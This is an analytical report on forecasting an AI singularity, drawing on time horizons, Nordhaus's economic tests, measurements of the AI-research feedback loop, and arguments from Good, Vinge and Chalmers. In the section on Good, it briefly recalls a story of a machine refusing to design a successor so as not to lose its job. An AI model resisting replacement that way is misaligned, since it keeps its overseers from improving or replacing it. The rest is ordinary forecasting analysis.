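Even perfect measurements might not reveal the shape of progress, because the shape depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" needs a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree represents the same change in temperature. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but AI capability has no such scale. Stretching or compressing the axis can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line, an exponential or a hyperbola.

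Fithian's analysis suggests this could matter a lot for time horizons. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI systems as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside this range. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Leading models crossed the easy stretch during the period that METR uses for its fastest doubling time. On the January suite, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of about an hour, which implies a doubling time of about 80 days. Over the next nine months, up to Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 113 days. These rough figures from three models suggest that some of the fast growth since 2024 came from crossing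 the easy stretch. A forecaster who extends the 89-day trend assumes that models will cross the hard stretch just as quickly.

Time horizons can also be estimated from real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on internal research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these rates into METR's formula gives only a rough result, because there are just two bands of task length. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

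*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also finds 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. It estimates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark give 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long. A constant gap of that size would only delay an exponential by about five doublings. But if agents are improving mainly on tasks they still often fail, as OpenAI's figures suggest, the 50% and 80% horizons will follow different curves, and a date forecast from one will not apply to the other.

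## What should be observable if a singularity is near, and is it observed?

A forecaster who extends a curve assumes that the past pattern will continue. Another approach is to test what a theory of the singularity implies about things people can already measure. Nordhaus did this for the American economy. More recently, economists and AI evaluators have tried to do it for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

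### Nordhaus's model

In Nordhaus's model, from a January 2017 draft, firms make a single product from labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Labour grows slowly or not at all, capital improves at a steady rate, and people reinvest a fixed share of output. Each improvement in capital adds more to growth when capital's share of income is larger.

Whether capital's share of income rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital as capital gets cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.25, a 1% fall in the price of capital relative to wages leads firms to use about 1.25% more capital per worker, so they spend slightly more on capital relative to labour. At any elasticity above 1, capital's share rises towards 100% as capital keeps getting cheaper. At exactly 1, the shares stay constant and growth settles at a steady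 rate. Below 1, firms spend relatively less on capital, its share shrinks towards zero, and output per head eventually stops growing.

In that last case growth has no upper limit. Once capital earns nearly all income, output is roughly proportional to the amount of capital times its quality. Because people reinvest a fixed share of output, capital grows faster as its quality improves. If quality rises by 10% a year, the growth rate of capital also rises by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. Output is still finite at every date, so the formula has no pole, which is why Nordhaus needed his threshold of 20% growth a year.

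In his simulation (elasticity 1.25, capital improving by 10% a year), labour stays constant and growth takes off after about 70 years. Wages also rise, by 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income is falling toward zero.

The timing is very sensitive to the elasticity. In this kind of model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to effective capital per worker (amount times quality) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. Suppose capital's share of income has to rise from 40% to 80%, which multiplies the ratio by six. Effective capital per worker then has to grow about 360 million-fold if the elasticity is 1.1, about 7,800-fold if it is 1.25, and 36-fold if it is 2.

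### Six tests on American data

Nordhaus compared the model's predictions with American data ending between 2012 and 2015. Two of the six tests were weakly positive.

| Quantity | Prediction if a singularity is near | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | Above 1 | 1.08 or 0.66 for 1948–2014, depending on the assumptions | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
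| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Down 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | About 5% in 1960 and 10% in 2012 | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology | Accelerating, if official figures miss gains in computing | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

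The elasticity matters most and is the hardest to measure, because a rise in capital's share of income could mean that firms substitute capital for labour easily or that new technology favoured capital. Nordhaus's estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if technology favoured neither input and 0.66 if it steadily favoured one. Other economists' estimates range from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25. For information equipment alone, Nordhaus's estimate is 1.57 for the period since 1929 but only 0.71 since 2000. As this equipment got cheaper after 2000, its share of the capital stock fell.

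The productivity result is clearer. The model's central prediction is that productivity accelerates, but productivity growth had been slow since 1970. Even an acceleration would have been weak evidence, because other causes could also produce it. The capital stock also wasn't growing faster than output. Computers were still growing relative to output, but the rate fell from 21% a year in the 1990s to 6% after 2000.

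The sixth test addresses an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss an explosion of productivity in digital technology. Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline's measured productivity will jump, because it will seem to produce more from the same inputs. He found no such broad jump. Productivity in computer and electronic products grew by almost 8% a year, but no other industry exceeded 3%.

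This check doesn't cover the products consumers buy directly, which make up about 2.5% of national output. Nordhaus calculated that overlooking improvements of 10% a year in these products would understate annual productivity growth by only 0.025 percentage points. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, ten times as much. That would be a quarter of measured annual growth since 2000, though far too little to hide growth of 20% a year.

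The two positive tests put the singularity about a century away, but both dates are extrapolations. One extends the trend in capital's share of income, which reaches 80% in 2100. For the other, information capital's share of the capital stock, Nordhaus assumed constant percentage growth and again used the 80% level, although in his simulation that level refers to capital's share of income. His figures for information equipment and intellectual property add up to 4.6% of the stock in 1960 and 10.1% in 2012. At the same percentage growth, this share would reach 80% in about 2150. With linear growth, it would take until after 2600.

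### Could the tests miss a singularity?

Nordhaus published the paper in a journal in 2021, but no data file in its archive, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), has changed since September 2019. His tests were therefore too early to detect any effect of ChatGPT and its successors. For more recent evidence on productivity, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These are opinions, not measurements, but they suggest nothing close to growth of 20% a year.

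Economic totals could also lag behind a sudden change. Nordhaus expected the approach to a singularity to "flash warning signals", and in his simulation capital's share rises for decades before growth takes off. The rise takes that long because he assumed that capital improves by only 10% a year. With the same elasticity, if effective capital per worker began to double every year, capital's share would go from 40% to 80% in about 13 years.

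Even then, the share would rise by more than three percentage points in the first year, several times its recent pace, so economists would probably notice. The signal would be weaker if only information capital improved this fast, because such capital was only a tenth of the capital stock in 2012. The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by 2015, but much weaker evidence that none can begin before 2100.

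In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with stronger assumptions than Roodman's fit to long-run output. They still accepted the results as evidence against a singularity soon, and based on economic arguments of this kind, they put the chance of one by 2100 somewhat below 50%. They also argued that slow growth tends to persist, which would delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years.

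*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, called the tests a good standard for future work but noted that other economic models of a singularity are possible. It also pointed out that innovation never speeds up in Nordhaus's model. Capital improves by 10% a year throughout, and growth accelerates only because capital replaces labour. But in an intelligence explosion, better AI makes the next improvement come sooner. That could happen inside a few companies while capital's share of national income barely moved, so testing for it requires data on AI research.

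### How strong would the research loop have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues start with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Past progress can make further improvements easier or harder to find. If a 1% rise in efficiency increases the yearly gain by more than 1%, growth accelerates even if research effort stays constant, but if the increase is less than 1%, growth slows unless effort keeps rising.

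In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the response has been well below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues note that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho reached a similar conclusion for software in a 2024 study on estimating the production of ideas. The historical record alone therefore gives no reason to expect software research to accelerate without more researchers or computing power.

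AI could change this by doing some of the research. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help to find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues say that progress is self-sustaining if it accelerates even when staff and computing power stay fixed. In their model, this requires

r × e × c > 1

where r is the return to research, or how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. The second term, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third, c, is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

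They set r to 1, because efficiency and research inputs had each been roughly tripling every year, and c to 6.5, based on the relation between computing power and scores. The loop is then self-sustaining if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would be self-sustaining only if switching to Opus 4.8 raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

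Anthropic's engineers, surveyed for the company's Claude Mythos Preview system card, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any gain from AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point, which is a fourfold increase spread over 16 points. They concluded that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

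The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and the paper describes it as very likely too high. It also covers only labour, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only about 1.6 times, or 3% per point. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger.

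The paper also includes a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year once all stages of training are counted. If research inputs still only triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. But inputs may now be growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

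In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop above the threshold might weaken. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. If that step eventually needed no computing power, overall efficiency would double, and any further gains would have to come from the other step. AI may also improve mainly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as optimising code, and not much at most paid work. In both cases, research could accelerate with little effect on the economic series that Nordhaus examined.

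### What have the laboratories measured?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Most of that evidence is self-reported. Anthropic counts a sustained doubling of the pace of progress as a dramatic acceleration. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 did not find such a doubling, although thezvi reports that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

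METR, an outside evaluator, then examined the company's records. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's index of test results has been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

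METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 summary of the debate, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which matters if the yardstick counts only the part that AI causes. Cotra, commenting on her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

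Anthropic had not yet published its own assessment. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company report on the question. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

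Progress can double in speed without a self-sustaining loop. If each improvement leads to another that is half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or twice the first improvement. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop at half the critical strength would similarly double the pace of progress eventually, provided that staff and computing power kept growing as before. At the strength implied by their 9% estimate, the pace would level off at about 2.3 times its original level. A speed-up near 2 is therefore about what their estimate implies, and Anthropic could meet its yardstick without being close to an intelligence explosion. The better sign of an explosion would be a speed-up that kept increasing when inputs were not growing any faster.

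Staff surveys give much larger numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR drew this figure from interviews and informal Slack polls. If it is accurate and progress has still only about doubled, something other than labour must be holding research back. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks, so exaggeration is a more likely explanation, but Anthropic redacted much of the bottleneck analysis.

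Anthropic also uses its own models to rate how much of its AI research Claude carries out. It put the share that Claude leads, under human supervision, at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The futurist Ramez Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the company's graph shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously.

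Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Counting labour as a third of research effort gives a figure close to that, five. He also relies on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time, and a fully autonomous researcher would have to complete long chains of such tasks. The length of the tasks the models could do with 80% reliability was about the same in July 2026 as its average over the first seven months of the year.

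These records are better evidence about autonomy than about the strength of the loop. An AI model that needs a person's help every 15 minutes can still make that person much faster, and the condition in Cunningham and colleagues' model depends on total research effort, whether people or AI supply it. Naam, writing before METR's report, argued in part that progress had not yet accelerated. METR's estimate weakens that argument, at least for Anthropic, but not his other main argument, that each further improvement will be harder to find.

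The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found diminishing returns. AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. METR ran a small direct test using a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Entrants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and The Decoder reports that each further 1% took people roughly 16 hours. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised entry and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. This is a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements, but a self-sustaining loop would have to keep working after those ran out.

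Experiments could measure the strength of the loop more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much a more capable model increases researchers' output, and another that gives research teams different amounts of staff and computing power. They also ask companies to publish their spending on each research input. The fastest-growing input may be the computing power that laboratories use to run AI models for their own research, but outsiders have almost no data on it.

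## What can argument and expert judgement establish without a fitted model?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure a loop that the statistician I. J. Good had described about sixty years earlier without any measurements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual task would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He also thought people would probably build such a machine before 2000. The argument is much better supported than the date, and the same is true of several later conjectures.

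### Good's argument

Set out as premises and conclusion, the argument runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. It would do so, and its successors would do the same.
5. The result would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

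A machine defined as better than people at every intellectual activity must also be better at designing machines, since few people would deny that this is an intellectual activity. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made explicit the next step, that because people designed the first such machine, a machine better at design than people can design something better than itself.

It is less certain that people can build the machine at all. Good relied on a theory of how networks of neurons might store memories and meanings. He expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement and handled ordinary language well, which is broadly what AI companies now build. The machine might also refuse to design a successor. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job, and he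 answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

A series of ever better machines need not be an explosion, though. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the last. Every machine is better than its predecessor, but ten redesigns take 1,023 years. Good's premises allow this because they do not specify how long each improvement takes or how large it is. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had allowed for a ceiling on machine intelligence, although he thought the odds were against one. In a note printed with that essay, the editor added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

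Good gave much less support for his date. In 1962, the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. He estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, but doubted that funders would provide more than about £100 million, less than 1% of that. These figures give little reason to expect success before 2000, and Good described his conclusions as "primarily the opinions of the writer".

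In the 1962 essay he had guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". The two dates are compatible, since someone whose best guess is 1978 can also think success by 2000 is more likely than not. But neither date follows from the argument about machines designing machines, which would be just as strong if the guess had been 2078. No ultraintelligent machine was built in the twentieth century, which refuted the date but not the argument.

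### Vinge's range

Vinge (1993) was more definite in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years.

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Having several routes made him more confident, since one could succeed if another failed. He also argued that no government could stop the process, because each step in automation gives such an advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. These arguments are about whether the singularity will happen and don't help to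 date it, since they would apply equally well if it took two centuries.

Vinge based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Three of his four routes depend on it, so they are not fully independent, and a halt in hardware progress would delay all three. The timing also depends on the computing power of a brain, which nobody knew. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing the smaller gap takes about 15 years and the larger about 50, so the same trend gives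 either 2007 or 2042.

Even a correct estimate of the brain's computing power would give only the earliest likely date. Vinge thought the software would need many false starts, so he expected the machines to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He had no trend he could use to estimate that delay. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* used similar reasoning to argue for superintelligence in the first third of this century, but accepted that Moore's law must fail sooner or later.

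Vinge predicted that, as a singularity approached, automation would replace higher- and higher-level jobs and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. He thought the time an idea took to spread had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, but conceded that he might just be losing his imagination as he aged. If no singularity was coming, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. These signs make his conjecture easier to test than most, though he attached no numbers to them.

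### Objections from 1998

Participants raised several other objections in the 1998 discussion where Hanson asked Vinge to name a measure of progress. One wrote that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that something always resists. This is mathematically right. The hyperbola tabulated at the start of the report has X growing by X²/1,000 a year from a start of 100. Multiplying that growth by (1 − X/10,000) lowers the first year's growth rate by only 1%, too little to notice in real data, but X then levels off at 10,000 instead of going to infinity. Even so, X rises a hundredfold, which could be enough to transform society.

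The novelist David Brin counted Vinge among the many people who had hoped that technology would transform human existence, including enthusiasts for eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. That history is a reason for caution about any new hope of this kind. Yet Brin thought a singularity highly likely, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". The awfulness of an outcome is not evidence about whether it will happen, and without a model it is hard to tell how much such feelings have influenced a forecast.

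The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Vinge seemed to combine the three main meanings of "singularity". He doubted that the future would be unpredictable, because the first superintelligence might have the values its creators chose, and people could then foresee some of its behaviour. He guessed that once the hardware was good enough, the software might follow within a few years. But he said that nobody could be sure, and that a harder software problem would delay the singularity until someone solved it or found a way to copy human brains into computers.

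### Centuries instead of decades

The philosopher Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 with a timescale for each step. He distinguished human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence, which he suggested would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that human-level AI will exist "before long", that AI beyond any human will follow "soon after", and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. Each premise holds only if nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, as disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could.

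Chalmers defended the first premise in two ways. First, if the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, they will be able to produce AI. Second, if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent has to make a specific objection, such as that non-physical processes influence the brain or that evolution needed enormous luck. Chalmers thought the evidence was against such views but did not consider the matter settled.

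This argument gives only a very loose date, because "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so he rejected forecasts based on hardware trends. He personally would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He did not derive either opinion from his premises. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) were similarly cautious, writing that humans "may" create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion may follow.

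Argument alone can sometimes produce a duration. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's reasoning from 1996, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work, measured in the designers' subjective time. Once the designers are machines, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because they think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + …, or four years. But the four years begin when machines match people, and the argument does not establish when that will happen. It also assumes that doubling the speed never becomes harder. Chalmers noted that physics rules out an infinite result, though speed and intelligence could still go far beyond the human range.

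### Can a break with the past have a date?

An intelligence explosion would break the pattern that a fitted curve extends, because machines would replace people as the designers of new machines. Vinge compared it with the rise of humans. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, but people can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A curve fitted to the earlier pace of animal evolution would not have predicted this speedup. The lack of a fitted model is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the claim of an intelligence explosion, and Sandberg accepts that historical trends can probably neither support nor refute it.

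If the past is no guide, past data cannot count against an intelligence explosion in either 2030 or 2130, so a forecaster needs some other reason to prefer 2030. Vinge relied on a trend in hardware, which he needed to continue until machines surpassed people, with the old patterns failing only afterwards. Defending his date by saying that the past is no guide therefore means giving up the main evidence for it.

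Data other than past examples can help to predict an unprecedented event. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor in layers, measured the neutrons as it grew, and worked out in advance roughly which layer would make a chain reaction sustain itself. Nobody had produced such a reaction before, but the group understood the mechanism and could measure how close the reactor was to the threshold. The nearest equivalent measurement for an intelligence explosion is the strength of the research loop, which Cunningham and colleagues could estimate only loosely.

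The argument that smarter machines make progress faster does not establish that progress would become infinite in a finite time, because it fits equations with and without that result. Sandberg describes Moravec's attempts to turn Vinge's idea into equations. In the first, computer speed rises exponentially with the stock of knowledge, and computers produce new knowledge in proportion to their speed. If human engineers alone would have doubled computer speed every 18 months, speed in this version becomes infinite about 26 months after computers take over the research. Moravec then tried less optimistic relations between knowledge and speed, and many of these also had a pole, a finite time at which the solution becomes infinite. But the pole can depend on a small detail of the equation. If knowledge X grows at the rate X(1 + log X), there is no pole, but squaring the logarithm produces one.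 Sandberg found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion would happen, and thought that building one might require some way to limit what superhuman minds could do.

### Starting probabilities for a first event

A forecaster with neither a trend nor a measured mechanism can still give a probability. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, covers repeated trials whose chance of success is unknown. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the outset, then after n failures in a row the probability that the next trial succeeds is

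1/(n + 2)

Treat each year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, as one failed attempt to build human-level AI. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures, so the probability for 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%. To find the probability by a later year, multiply the chances of continued failure:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 94/95 = 71/95

The chance of 24 more failures is about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of success by the end of 2050. After n years of failure, the probability of success within m further years is m/(n + m + 1). It reaches 50% when m is n + 1, so the even-odds date is always about as far in the future as the starting year is in the past.

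The answer therefore depends heavily on when the counting starts. A forecaster could start counting in 1956, in about 1760 with the Industrial Revolution, or in 2012, when deep learning began to dominate AI research.

| First year of counting | Chance by 2050, Laplace's rule | Even odds, Laplace's rule | Chance by 2050 if the first year's chance is 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 8% | 2293 | 4% |
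| 1956 | 25% | 2097 | 6% |
| 2012 | 62% | 2041 | 7% |

In 2021 Davidson developed an alternative to Laplace's rule that he called semi-informative priors. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, which would have been absurdly optimistic in 1956. Davidson instead based the first year's chance on how often comparable things had happened, such as researchers achieving an ambitious technology or proving a well-known mathematical conjecture. His estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 300 in the middle. Using 1 in 300, the probability of success in the next year after n years of failure is 1/(n + 300). The last column of the table shows the results.

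The starting year now makes little difference, because a few decades of failure are weak evidence against something that was unlikely in any one year. The chance assumed for the first year matters more. Counting from 1956, 1 in 100 gives a 12% chance by 2050, and 1 in 1,000 gives 2%. Davidson also counted trials by the growth of research effort and computing power instead of calendar years, which gave higher figures because both were growing fast. His central estimate was about an 8% chance by 2036 of machines that could do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person.

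These priors are called "semi-informative" because they leave out most of what people know about AI, including what current systems can do. They are starting points to adjust using that evidence. They concern human-level AI, so dating an intelligence explosion would also require Good's further steps. They show that a forecaster without a model can still give a probability between zero and one. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* argues that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption. Someone who leaves human-level AI out of a scenario for 2050 is also forecasting, at least implicitly, that it will not exist by then.

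### Surveys and panels

Surveys measure what experts believe. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' date for a 50% chance has since moved to 2042.

The 2023 survey also asked when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so this should happen no later than the automation of every task. Yet respondents put it in 2116, 69 years after their 2047 date for tasks. The occupation question came after others about particular jobs, which may have led respondents to think of obstacles. Respondents also tended to give later dates when given a year and asked for a probability than when given a probability and asked for a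 year. These differences are much larger than the five-year move from 2047 to 2042.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

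The 50% chance of arrival by 2050 assumes that arrival happens before 2100, a condition that headlines can easily omit. The chance of arrival before 2100 is 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. This figure is rough because it multiplies two medians. The event also depends partly on opinion, since most of the panel must agree that it has happened.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the community's dates in late July 2026 were much earlier. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass several tests, including a conversation test, school mathematics and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its question about the first general AI system requires a harder conversation test and the physical skill to assemble a model car.

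| Forecasters | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047, since moved to 2042 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
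| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

Much of the gap of almost ninety years between these groups' dates comes from their different definitions, although the groups probably also disagree about the speed of progress. None of the questions is about an intelligence explosion, so anyone who uses the answers to date a singularity has to add an assumption about what happens after human-level AI.

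Averaging many opinions can improve a forecast when people hold different evidence. An engineer may know about chip supply and a psychologist about what machines still cannot do, and an average draws on both. Averaging also reduces errors that people make independently. If each person's date is typically wrong by 20 years and the errors are independent, the average of ten dates is typically wrong by about six years, and the average of 1,700 by about six months.

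Forecasters who read the same papers and look at the same METR chart do not make independent errors. If each person's error has a standard deviation of 20 years, and half the variance comes from something they all share, the average of ten forecasts is typically wrong by about 14.8 years and the average of 1,700 by 14.1. A large survey can therefore measure expert opinion precisely while leaving the date of the event almost as uncertain as a small survey would. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have argued that forecasts of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy.

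For the same reason, a change in the average is new evidence only to someone who lacks the information behind it. If researchers moved their median forecast from 2047 to 2042 because they had seen AI systems complete longer tasks, a forecaster who already uses METR's time horizons would count the same evidence twice by moving the date again. If they moved it because of unpublished results in their own laboratories, the survey would give outsiders information that they could not get from METR's data. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from a median date alone, so a survey is more useful when it also records respondents' reasons.

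## Does a detailed simulation add evidence to its authors' judgement?

Some forecasters write out their reasoning as a calculation, using their own estimates where they lack data. Readers can inspect and change each assumption. But a calculation with many guessed inputs can look more like a measurement than it is. Critics made this complaint about two influential AI forecasts, one from 2020 and one from 2025.

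### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI system, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared what the training would require with what a developer could buy:

1. She estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020, using biology as a guide.
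2. She assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three years.
3. She assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years.
4. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached about 1% of the output of the largest economy.

The forecast date is the first year in which the budget covers the requirement.

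The first step is the most uncertain. One anchor is the computation a person's brain performs by the age of about 30. At perhaps 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, that is 10^24 operations. Another is the computation that all animal nervous systems performed during evolution, roughly 10^41 operations. Cotra gave these two extremes 5% and 10% of the weight, and most of the rest to anchors in between, which assume an artificial neural network comparable to a brain and use trends in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need.

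On her assumptions, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by about two and a half years while spending is growing, and by about four years once spending has reached its limit. The two extreme anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the dates they imply are roughly 45 to 70 years apart. Her preferred weights gave a 50% chance by about 2052, while inputs she considered aggressive and conservative gave about 2040 and 2090. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had come to think automating AI research would be enough.

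Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the amount of computation a brain uses has no causal link to when AI arrives. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to predict the date of human-level AI. Brains and AI systems use computation differently, and the amount an AI system needs depends on algorithms not yet found. He also pointed out that Moravec had used a similar method in the 1980s and got a date of about 2010.

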